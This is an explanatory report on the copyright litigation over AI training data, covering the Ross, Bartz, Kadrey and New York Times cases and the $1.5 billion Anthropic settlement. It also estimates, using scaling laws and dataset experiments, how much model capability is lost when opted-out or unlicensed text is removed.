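Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to teach its system which passages answered which legal questions. Each memo had a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor's staff based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Thomson Reuters says it had already refused Ross a licence (Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*).

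In February 2025, a trial court ruled against Ross Intelligence over 2,243 headnotes, in the first American decision on fair use and AI training data. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Its opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

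Brinsa (2026) sets out the court's reasoning in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The court considered Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because Ross and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law. Ross compared itself to programmers whom courts had allowed to copy code because they needed it to make their software compatible. The judges replied that Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, and that "ease is not a justification for copying". The second fair use factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are largely factual. The third went against Ross, even though it had taken a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because each headnote is a complete work and Ross had not needed any of them.

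The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for the original work. Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The court also found that a market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). That title overstates the ruling, because the court considered the licensing market alongside a direct competitor with nearly the same purpose and did not say that such a market always defeats fair use.

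Rightholders and their critics have drawn opposite lessons from *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea.

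A chatbot developer has a better argument than Ross about the purpose of its copying, since a model trained on novels also writes emails and computer code. The remark about ease could cause it more trouble, because a developer with trillions of other tokens will find it hard to prove that it needed any particular book. But the ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and most of the suits against frontier developers are in California and New York.

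Ross had closed its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, four years before a court rejected its fair use defence. Litigation can therefore stop a small AI company before any judgment, while the largest developers can afford to keep training during a lawsuit.

### Bartz v Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from shadow libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the pirated copies and the scans into what it called a central library, from which it selected books for training.

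In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately. He held that training on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative, and he compared the model to a reader who learns to write by reading. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also held that the scanning was fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and Anthropic did not distribute the files. But he held that fair use did not cover keeping a permanent library of pirated books, some of which the company might never train on. Buying a copy later would not remove Anthropic's liability for the piracy, though it might reduce the damages.

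This lets developers lawfully get books without asking permission, by buying one copy of each, scanning it in the United States and training on the scan there. Even if scanning doubled the cost of each book, the total would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The author would earn one royalty on a new copy and nothing on a second-hand one. A notice on the copyright page refusing AI training would probably make no difference, because Alsup's reasoning depended on which copies Anthropic owned and what it did with them, not on the authors' consent.

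Buying copies to train on has limits. E-books and journals usually come with licence terms that may forbid scanning or training, and most web articles are not sold individually. Alsup's ruling also doesn't bind other judges, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it, so developers who rely on it risk a higher court disagreeing in a later case.

### Kadrey v Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same San Francisco court. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm. Meta won because they had no evidence of that harm.

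Chhabria nevertheless thought that unlicensed training would often be unlawful because of market dilution. A model trained on romance novels, for example, can produce thousands of new ones quickly and cheaply. If readers buy those, human authors lose sales even though no AI novel copies theirs. Alsup had dismissed this harm by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would create more competing books, but Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can produce books on that scale.

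Chhabria is right about the scale, but it is less clear that scale should matter under copyright law. Copyright ordinarily protects authors from copies and close imitations of their work, and a publisher cannot normally sue a rival for releasing many cheaper books in the same genre. An appeals court could accept his facts and still reject his theory.

If higher courts adopt this theory, buying and scanning books will no longer be legally safe, because the harm comes from what the model writes, whether the developer trained on a pirated file or a bought copy. Chhabria did not expect this to halt AI development, because he thought companies expecting to make enormous sums from their models would find a way to pay authors. His decision covers only the thirteen plaintiffs, since the case was not a class action. It also left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others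 while downloading them.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

After Alsup's ruling, a jury still had to decide how much Anthropic owed for the pirated library. American law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A novelist suing alone over one book could win $150,000 at most, which might not cover her legal fees. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners, so the same sums per work applied to hundreds of thousands of books.

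| Damages per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion |

Even a 5% chance of the highest award meant an expected loss of $3.6 billion, more than twice the settlement. The risk looked larger before the parties agreed on a list of books, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can hardly risk a verdict it couldn't pay, even if it thinks the verdict is unlikely. Anthropic agreed to settle about three months before the trial was due to begin.

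Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books, and owners have claimed about 91% of them (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). She awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. That leaves roughly $2,900 per book before other costs, and an author may have to share it with a publisher. Some owners objected that the sum was too small. Others left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

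Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files, but it does not have to destroy, retrain or withdraw any Claude model, even though the suit was about training. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future, but under Alsup's ruling it doesn't need one for books it has bought. In September 2025, the month the settlement became public, Anthropic raised $13 billion, almost nine times what it had agreed to pay.

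The settlement gives developers a strong reason to avoid shadow libraries. It is much weaker evidence of what authors could demand for training itself, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on that issue.

### The New York cases

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Stein in New York is now hearing its case alongside those of book authors and other news publishers. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, and both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. He had not done so by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

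The US government sided with the developers, telling the court that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs, including this one, but left out the brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and backs neither side. The foundation thinks that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not. If Judge Stein agreed, publishers could charge for retrieval but still could not control training.

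The publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole articles to deliver news to readers, the same purpose as a newspaper's. They rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, under which a copier whose purpose is close to the original's needs a good justification. They say OpenAI and Microsoft have none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise.

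That argument fits well with the Third Circuit's remark about ease, and it might win the publishers a lot of money. But if the experts are right, taking the articles away would do little to slow a frontier model. As their articles become less necessary for training, the publishers gain a stronger legal case but lose power to hold training back. OpenAI faces the reverse problem. If it told the court that it could not do without the news, it would give every newspaper a reason to charge more.

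A less conspicuous dispute is over how to count the works. The publishers want statutory damages for each article, or at least $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. But the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If Stein counted, say, every hundred articles as one compilation, the minimum would fall to $81 million. That could matter to OpenAI almost as much as a partial win on fair use.

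How OpenAI got the articles may also matter, as it did for Anthropic's books. In September 2026 the court unsealed material about paywalls, which could encourage more lawsuits and help publishers in licensing talks (Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*). Mills reports that Canadian publishers who sued Anthropic in October also accuse it of circumventing technical protections. A publisher that wins on these grounds could make a developer pay for how it collected the text, even if training on it was fair use.

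The news site Raw Story accuses OpenAI of removing authors' names and copyright notices from its articles before training on them. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 because Raw Story had not shown any concrete harm, but a federal appeals court in New York revived it on 4 December 2026 (Raw Story (2026)). The appeals court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. This kind of claim is useful to small publishers because, unlike an ordinary infringement suit, it does not require them to have registered their articles.

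### What have developers had to do?

| Remedy | Example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for pirated books | None |
| Deletion of datasets | Anthropic destroys the pirated files | None on existing models; it can train new ones on bought copies |
| Limits on outputs | Anthropic agrees to keep filters against reproducing song lyrics | Users see fewer lyrics; training continues |
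| Deletion or withdrawal of a model | No frontier model; Suno promises to retire its music generators | Licensed models replace the old ones |

The limits on lyrics come from a case that music publishers brought against Anthropic. In January 2025, the company agreed to keep its existing filters and apply them to new models. The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics during the case. The judge refused in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later. At a hearing in October 2026, she appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*).

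Suno, which makes songs from text prompts, has come closest to withdrawing its models. When it settled with Warner Music in November 2025, it said it would launch licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. A record company can get such terms because three large groups control most commercially successful recorded music, and a music generator has few other sources of it. Developers of general language models depend less on any three publishers.

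No frontier developer is known to have withdrawn or delayed a model because of an American copyright case. Outsiders would probably never find out if a company delayed a training run by two months to replace pirated books with scans. But the companies in these cases have kept releasing new models throughout the litigation.

American courts could go further by ordering a developer to destroy a model. The Copyright Act lets them order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *Times* asked in its complaint for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. The judge would first have to accept that a model contains copies, as the Munich court did with song lyrics. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set a precedent outside copyright in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without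 proper consent. Everalbum was a small company, and few people depended on its models.

To stop a developer from using a model, a rightholder normally has to show that money would not be adequate compensation and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Publishers cite the growing trade in training licences as evidence of market harm, but that trade also suggests that a fee would make up for their loss. Because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, a judge who found infringement would probably prefer ordering OpenAI to pay over ordering it to shut anything down.

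### Can a developer repair the infringement afterwards?

Developers often respond to complaints by changing a finished model. They can add a filter that blocks copied text, or use machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular training examples. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither method can cure infringement that took place during training.

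They first assume that these methods work perfectly, so that for every input the repaired model gives each output with the same probability as a model retrained without the disputed text. Even then, they argue, the developer has already infringed by copying the text. They add that a filtered model may remain an infringing copy if someone could recover the text from its weights, and that courts may have to apply remedies to the model itself to take away the developer's gains.

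The argument about past copying is sound if the training was unlawful, and Alsup reasoned similarly about books that Anthropic pirated and later bought. But if the original copying was lawful, there is no infringement to cure. Utsunomiya and colleagues think the fair use defense should fail because generative models compete with the works they were trained on, whereas Alsup and Chhabria both found training to be fair use on the facts before them.

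The claim that a model's weights still contain a copy of a work is convincing when developers rely on filters, which only hide the text. It is much weaker for perfect unlearning. If a model responded to every possible input exactly as though it had never seen a novel, nobody could extract the novel by prompting it, and it would be hard to say in what sense the weights still contained a copy. Real unlearning methods fall well short of this, so developers cannot yet rely on unlearning as a defense.

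Safeguards can still affect what a court orders, even if they don't erase liability. A judge deciding whether to order a model withdrawn will consider whether it is still causing harm, and a working filter is good evidence that it isn't. Safeguards in place from the start may also strengthen a fair use defense. Alsup noted that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from reaching users, which made it easier for him to find fair use. Developers therefore have good reason to install filters before anyone sues, though Anthropic still had to pay for the pirated books.

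## How much capability is lost when opted-out data is removed?

When researchers removed the websites that had opted out by January 2025 from the training data, small language models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and perhaps slightly worse in medicine. These results bear on the last of the five conditions for opt-outs to slow frontier training, that the model must be worse without the lost data. But the models tested were far smaller than frontier models, so the results may not carry over.

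### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of text it trains on. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the results to this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.
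- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word.
- A and α determine how much a small model adds to the loss, and how quickly this shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for a small amount of text.

This is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a model that the team trained to test it. The constants it first published were off, partly because its fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart. They fitted the formula again and got:

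L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With 15 trillion tokens, the last term is 0.032. Removing 10% of the data multiplies it by 0.9^−0.3658, or 1.039, which adds 0.0012 to the loss. Removing 90% multiplies it by 2.32 and adds 0.042. These increases are the same for a model of any size. For a model with 70 billion weights, the last column of the table converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token.

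| Data removed | Tokens left | Rise in loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 trillion | None | 14.51% |
| 10% | 13.5 trillion | 0.0012 | 14.49% |
| 50% | 7.5 trillion | 0.009 | 14.38% |
| 90% | 1.5 trillion | 0.042 | 13.92% |

In experiments, robots.txt opt-outs have removed close to 10% of training data. Opt-outs could remove about half if courts accept ordinary website terms as opt-outs, and a rule requiring permission for every work might remove 90% or more.

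A developer could also offset the loss with a larger model. According to the formula, increasing the model from 70 billion to 73 billion weights would offset losing 10% of the data, and offsetting a 90% loss would take about 550 billion weights. Neither model would need more computing to train than the original, because each would process less text, but the 550-billion-weight model would cost nearly eight times as much to run as the original.

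These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond its evidence, because 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the length of DeepMind's longest run. The choice of constants matters less, since DeepMind's original ones give larger but still small rises of 0.0022 for removing 10% of the data and 0.067 for removing 90%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's recommended split of a computing budget between model size and data holds up well, which gives the formula some support but does not test it at 15 trillion tokens.

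### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every token the same weight, whether it comes from a medical journal or a page of spam. It therefore describes the effect of losing a random tenth of a developer's text, but opt-outs are concentrated in particular subjects.

Suppose that one subject makes up 0.12% of the text and that every source on it opts out. If the model's loss on that subject rises by 1, the probability it typically gives the correct token there falls by nearly two thirds, which would be a severe failure. But the average loss over all text rises by only 0.0012, the same increase as from removing a random tenth of all the text.

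Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. It is an average that gives a drug dose no more weight than the word "the", although the dose matters much more to a doctor. Developers train their models further after this stage to follow instructions, write code and solve problems, and the formula doesn't cover that training. Measuring how opt-outs affect a model's abilities requires training models with and without the data and testing them.

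### Removing the sites that opted out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran this experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages. They removed every site whose robots.txt in January 2025 barred all crawlers or any of eleven AI crawlers, which took out 8% of the tokens. For a further comparison, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4%. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version.

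| Training data | Average on ten general tests | Average without Winogrande | Questions from *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5% | 41.4% | 28.9% |
| Opted-out sites removed | 42.8% | 41.1% | 27.5% |
| Opted-out sites and news publishers removed | 42.6% | 41.4% | 27.3% |

The filtered model's small lead on the general tests comes entirely from Winogrande, which has two possible answers to each question. The unfiltered model scored 52.2% on it, hardly better than guessing, and the filtered model scored 57.5%. Without Winogrande, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points. Differences this small are probably due to chance, so the experiment found no measurable loss of general knowledge.

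All three models were trained on the same number of tokens, because enough text remained after filtering. The experiment therefore tests whether opted-out pages are better training data than the pages that replaced them. The scaling law estimates the separate effect of having less text. Both effects appear to be small when opt-outs remove 8% of the data.

The filtered model did noticeably worse on factual questions that drew on tables, lists and databases, and on those containing false claims designed to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites, many of which had opted out, supply much of the tabular material, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation directly.

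### Apertus

The largest model trained on data filtered this way is much bigger, with 70 billion weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes this model and a version with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team identified the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text, then applied their January 2025 opt-outs to all its data, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

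Meta's Llama 3.1 models are the closest comparison, because they come in the same two sizes and Meta also trained them on about 15 trillion tokens. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | General language tests | MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 63.4% | 48.8% |
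| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 75.9% | 64.1% |

The two model families score about the same on general language tests, but on MMLU, Apertus is 1.8 points behind at the smaller size and 10.7 points behind at the larger one. The wider gap at the larger size is consistent with missing text hurting large models more, since they can retain rare facts that small models would not retain anyway.

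Other explanations are also plausible. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that a tight schedule kept them from working out how to set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for models of different sizes, so the 70B model may have trained less well. They also removed the pages that a classifier rated most toxic, and used a training method that skips some tokens so the model can't memorise whole passages. Meta's training data included pirated books, while Apertus relied mainly on public web data and code.

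Nobody trained an unfiltered version of Apertus, so these scores can't isolate the effect of opt-outs. They do show that a developer can respect opt-outs retroactively and still produce a competent model. Apertus was well behind the best open models of its time in mathematics and programming, but its developers had not yet used reinforcement learning, which many rivals had used to improve those skills.

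### Using only openly licensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) excludes much more text than opt-outs require. It contains eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or carries a licence allowing anyone to use it for any purpose. Its 30 sources include scientific papers, patents, court opinions, old books, Wikipedia and program code. It leaves out ordinary web pages that have no licence, even if their owners don't object to AI training.

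The first comparison used identical models with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on the filtered Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, averaged 40.8% across a set of standard tests, compared with 43.7% for the one trained on FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web pages. The Common Pile model was slightly ahead on MMLU (29.5% to 29.1%) but far behind on HellaSwag's questions about how everyday scenes continue (39.9% to 48.2%) and PIQA's questions about practical tasks (65.8% to 73.4%).

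Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Few sites of this kind have opted out. Much of the 2.9-point gap therefore probably comes from missing text that developers relying on Article 4 may still use, so the experiment overstates how much capability they would lose to opt-outs.

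The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 54.7% on eleven tests, while Meta's first Llama model, which was the same size and trained on about as much text, averaged 53.4%. The one trained on 2 trillion tokens averaged 57.4%, compared with 55.8% for Llama 2 and 58.8% for a model from DeepSeek.

Comma's lead over the first Llama comes from two programming tests. On the other nine tests, Comma averages 58.9% and Llama 59.9%. Programmers publish a great deal of code under open licences, so a model trained on openly licensed data is likely to do well on programming. Llama is also more than two years older than Comma, and data filtering improved in the meantime, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between identical small models.

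The bigger difficulty is the amount of text. After filtering, the Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens, 3% of a 15-trillion-token training set. The team had to repeat many sources six times to reach a trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion. If a developer cut its data from 15 trillion tokens to 460 billion and repeated nothing, the scaling law predicts that loss would rise by about 0.08. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 71.3% on the same tests as the Comma model with the smaller training budget, which scored 54.7%. The gap reflects Qwen3's far larger training budget as well as its different data, but a developer limited to openly licensed text would struggle to find enough to close it.

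At least one later model, TinyComma, was also trained on data from the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces the model, which has 1.8 billion weights and was trained on 169.5 billion tokens. In its developers' tests, it did better than other open models of about its size but worse than the 7-billion-weight Comma models. We can learn little about frontier models from these results, though they are useful evidence about small ones.

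Some text is both openly licensed and opted out. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, is among the largest sources that Fan and colleagues removed because of robots.txt. Its users' posts carry a Creative Commons licence, and they make up over 13% of the text used to train Comma. A developer that complies with the licence doesn't need Article 4 for those posts, so the opt-out shouldn't matter. But the licence requires crediting the author, and it is hard to trace a model's answer to the posts that influenced it.

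### News and recent events

News publishers opt out more than almost anyone else, but in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the model trained without articles from 1,158 of them did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time.

The questions based on *New York Times* articles in the earlier table did show a small loss, but they are weak evidence that the filtered model lost any knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 four-choice questions with the help of a language model. The unfiltered model answered 14 more correctly than the filtered one, but both scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. When the researchers trained a filtered model for much longer and added opted-out news near the end, its score barely changed, from 30.2% to 30.1%.

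The effect is small partly because copies of opted-out text remain on other sites. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents in the dataset shared a long identical passage with a *New York Times* article. After filtering removed the newspaper's own site, 0.267% still did, about three quarters of the original share. Some of these remaining documents were blogs that had republished whole articles.

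The experiment still estimates the effect of current opt-outs reasonably well, because a developer that filters by website will also keep copies of opted-out works that appear on other sites. It would underestimate the effect of a rule that covered every copy of a work, such as one that used a registry to match texts by their content.

Facts about recent and local events are harder to recover from copies. The tests mostly covered facts that other sites had had years to repeat. The story about Kozsó's dolphins probably appeared on only one or two sites. If its publisher had opted out, a model might never have learned of the plan, and no standard test would have detected the gap. A chatbot could still find such a story through retrieval if the site allowed it.

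### Medicine

The clearest sign of a loss was in medical text. Nine of the opted-out medical sites held about 10 billion tokens in the dataset, ten times as many as ten large news sites, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. Two companies control six of the nine medical sites. WebMD also owns MedicineNet and eMedicineHealth, and the company behind Healthline also runs Medical News Today and Psych Central.

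Fan and colleagues tested the importance of the medical sites by taking a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and training it on 100 billion more, with or without those sites. Including them raised the model's score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on questions about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%.

These gains are modest. PubMedQA's standard test has 500 questions, so the gain there amounts to eight more correct answers. The test normally supplies a research abstract with each question, so it partly tests reading. The result is a little more convincing because both scores rose, while adding opted-out news or mathematics sites did not have the same effect.

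The gain on PubMedQA appeared only in the longer training run. In the shorter run, of 100 billion tokens, the score was slightly lower with the medical sites (57.0%) than without them (57.4%). A better-trained model may make more use of specialist text, in which case short experiments would underestimate its value. But across the wider set of factual questions, the gap narrowed with longer training, so the evidence is mixed.

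A rule based on licences would remove much more medical text. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a small medical model whose developers wanted to release it under an open licence. They left out 1,226 of the 2,657 articles they had for its specialist training (46%) because their licences were too restrictive or missing. But some opted-out medical text is openly licensed. BioMed Central, one of the nine sites, publishes most of its articles under Creative Commons licences, and developers can often get these articles from public archives.

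### Smaller languages

Opt-outs should hurt a model's performance more in languages with little text online. For a model trained only on a language with a billion tokens, the scaling law predicts that removing 10% of them would raise its loss by about 0.042, as much as removing 90% of the data from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Models also learn from other languages, which should reduce the effect, but those languages can't supply some knowledge, such as local history or the names of village officials.

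One publisher can also hold a large share of the good text in a small language. An Estonian newspaper group that opts out might remove a tenth of the edited Estonian text on the web, while no single publisher could remove that large a share of edited English text.

There is little direct evidence of how much capability is lost when opted-out data is removed. The Apertus models were trained on data that excluded opted-out content. The 8B version beat Llama 3.1 8B by 6 points on INCLUDE, a multilingual benchmark, so respecting opt-outs didn't prevent good results across many languages. But about 40% of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English, which probably explains much of its lead, and the 70B version was 7 points behind its Llama counterpart.

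Its filter may also have missed many opt-outs in smaller languages, because the team checked only the million non-English sites with the most text, and sites in smaller languages are less likely to be among them. The 4% loss is an average across languages, so the loss in a few could be much larger. A convincing test would be to train matched models on one small language, with and without its opted-out sites, and ask them questions that only local sources could answer.

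### Would a frontier model lose more?

The results could differ at the frontier. Training Apertus 70B took about 7,000 times as much compute as training each of the 100-billion-token models in the experiment on opted-out sites, and frontier developers use even more. Larger models retain more rare facts, so removing a rare source could deprive them of more knowledge. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

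On their *New York Times* questions, the 1.5-billion-weight models scored 27% to 29%, while GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model from 2024, scored 89.8% without seeing the articles. GPT-4o may have learned the answers from the newspaper, from copies or from other reports of the same events, or it may have worked some of them out from the wording. Because the small models did little better than guessing, their results can't show which of these a large model depends on.

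The general tests have a similar weakness. Many cover school science or everyday situations, which thousands of websites discuss, so removing 8% of the text is unlikely to affect the answers. People now use frontier models for long programming projects and original mathematics. Mathematics and science sites were among the largest that Fan and colleagues removed, but their models were too small to test mathematical and scientific reasoning reliably.

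Losing 8% of the data also seems unlikely to reduce the general ability of frontier models much. Under the scaling law, the penalty for losing a fixed share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows, and a large dataset is more likely to contain the same fact in several places. The effect on specialist knowledge is less certain, because two or three companies may hold the only good sources.

A frontier developer could learn more by training two medium-sized models, one with opted-out medical sites and one without, at a small fraction of the cost of its main model. It could then use the difference in performance to work out how much a licence was worth. It would have little reason to publish the result, since a large difference would encourage publishers to raise their prices.

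## Can developers replace the data they lose?

Developers can probably replace most of the general ability that a model would have gained from opted-out text. They can train on the remaining text several times, generate more text with existing models, and train the new model on problems whose answers a program can check. These methods are much worse at replacing facts that appeared only in the opted-out text.

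### Has public text run out?

The best-known forecast of when developers would use up the public web is *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in 2022 and later revised. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token takes up four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the index's total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

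Much of that text is junk, so Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, assumed that only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training. It then multiplied the remainder by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once, and estimated an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that they would match the stock of available text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. In 2022, it had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised the date after other researchers found that well-filtered web pages could be better training text than books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The 2028 estimate is uncertain too, given that the previous one moved by four years.

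At 2.4-fold growth, the largest training set would now hold about 58 trillion tokens. The published totals are lower. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder, slightly fewer than the 36 trillion used for Qwen3 a year earlier. Leading American developers do not publish their totals. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is only 11% of the estimated stock, so Elon Musk's claim that AI training had exhausted all human data looks premature. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* also disputes the claim.

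The best text is scarcer. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, only 15% of the 6.75 trillion tokens of web text graded for quality reached the top tier.

Opt-outs shrink the stock of available data, which brings forward the date when training sets would use it all. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, losing 10% of the stock would bring that date forward by about six weeks, losing half by nine or ten months, and losing 90% by a little over two and a half years.

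A shortage of good public text may already limit AI progress without stopping it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI would have improved faster in 2025 if there had been more good internet text, but that new training techniques kept up the overall pace.

### Repeating and filtering what is left

The simplest substitute for missing text is to go through the remaining text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how well this works. One with 8.7 billion weights made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made a single pass over 178 billion different tokens. They fitted their results to this formula:

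D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have worked equally well. R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and was estimated at about 15.

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 14.9 trillion |
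| Unlimited | 16 trillion |

By this formula, a developer that lost half of a 15-trillion-token dataset could make two passes over the rest and get the equivalent of 14.8 trillion. If it lost 90%, ten passes would give it the equivalent of 11.7 trillion.

Newer experiments found less benefit from heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But after four to ten passes, depending on how much text the model gets for each weight, repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. For a model with 70 billion weights and a 15-trillion-token training run, their formula predicts that this happens at about ten passes, so the developer that lost 90% of its data would get the equivalent of 8.3 trillion fresh tokens. Some of their heavily repeated runs produced worse models than a single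 pass did.

They also found that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed amount of text, about 15 at 127 million weights but only four at 2 billion. Frontier models are far larger than either, so a developer would need to run its own tests before relying on ten passes. Better training methods may help a little. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that randomly masking parts of the text has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

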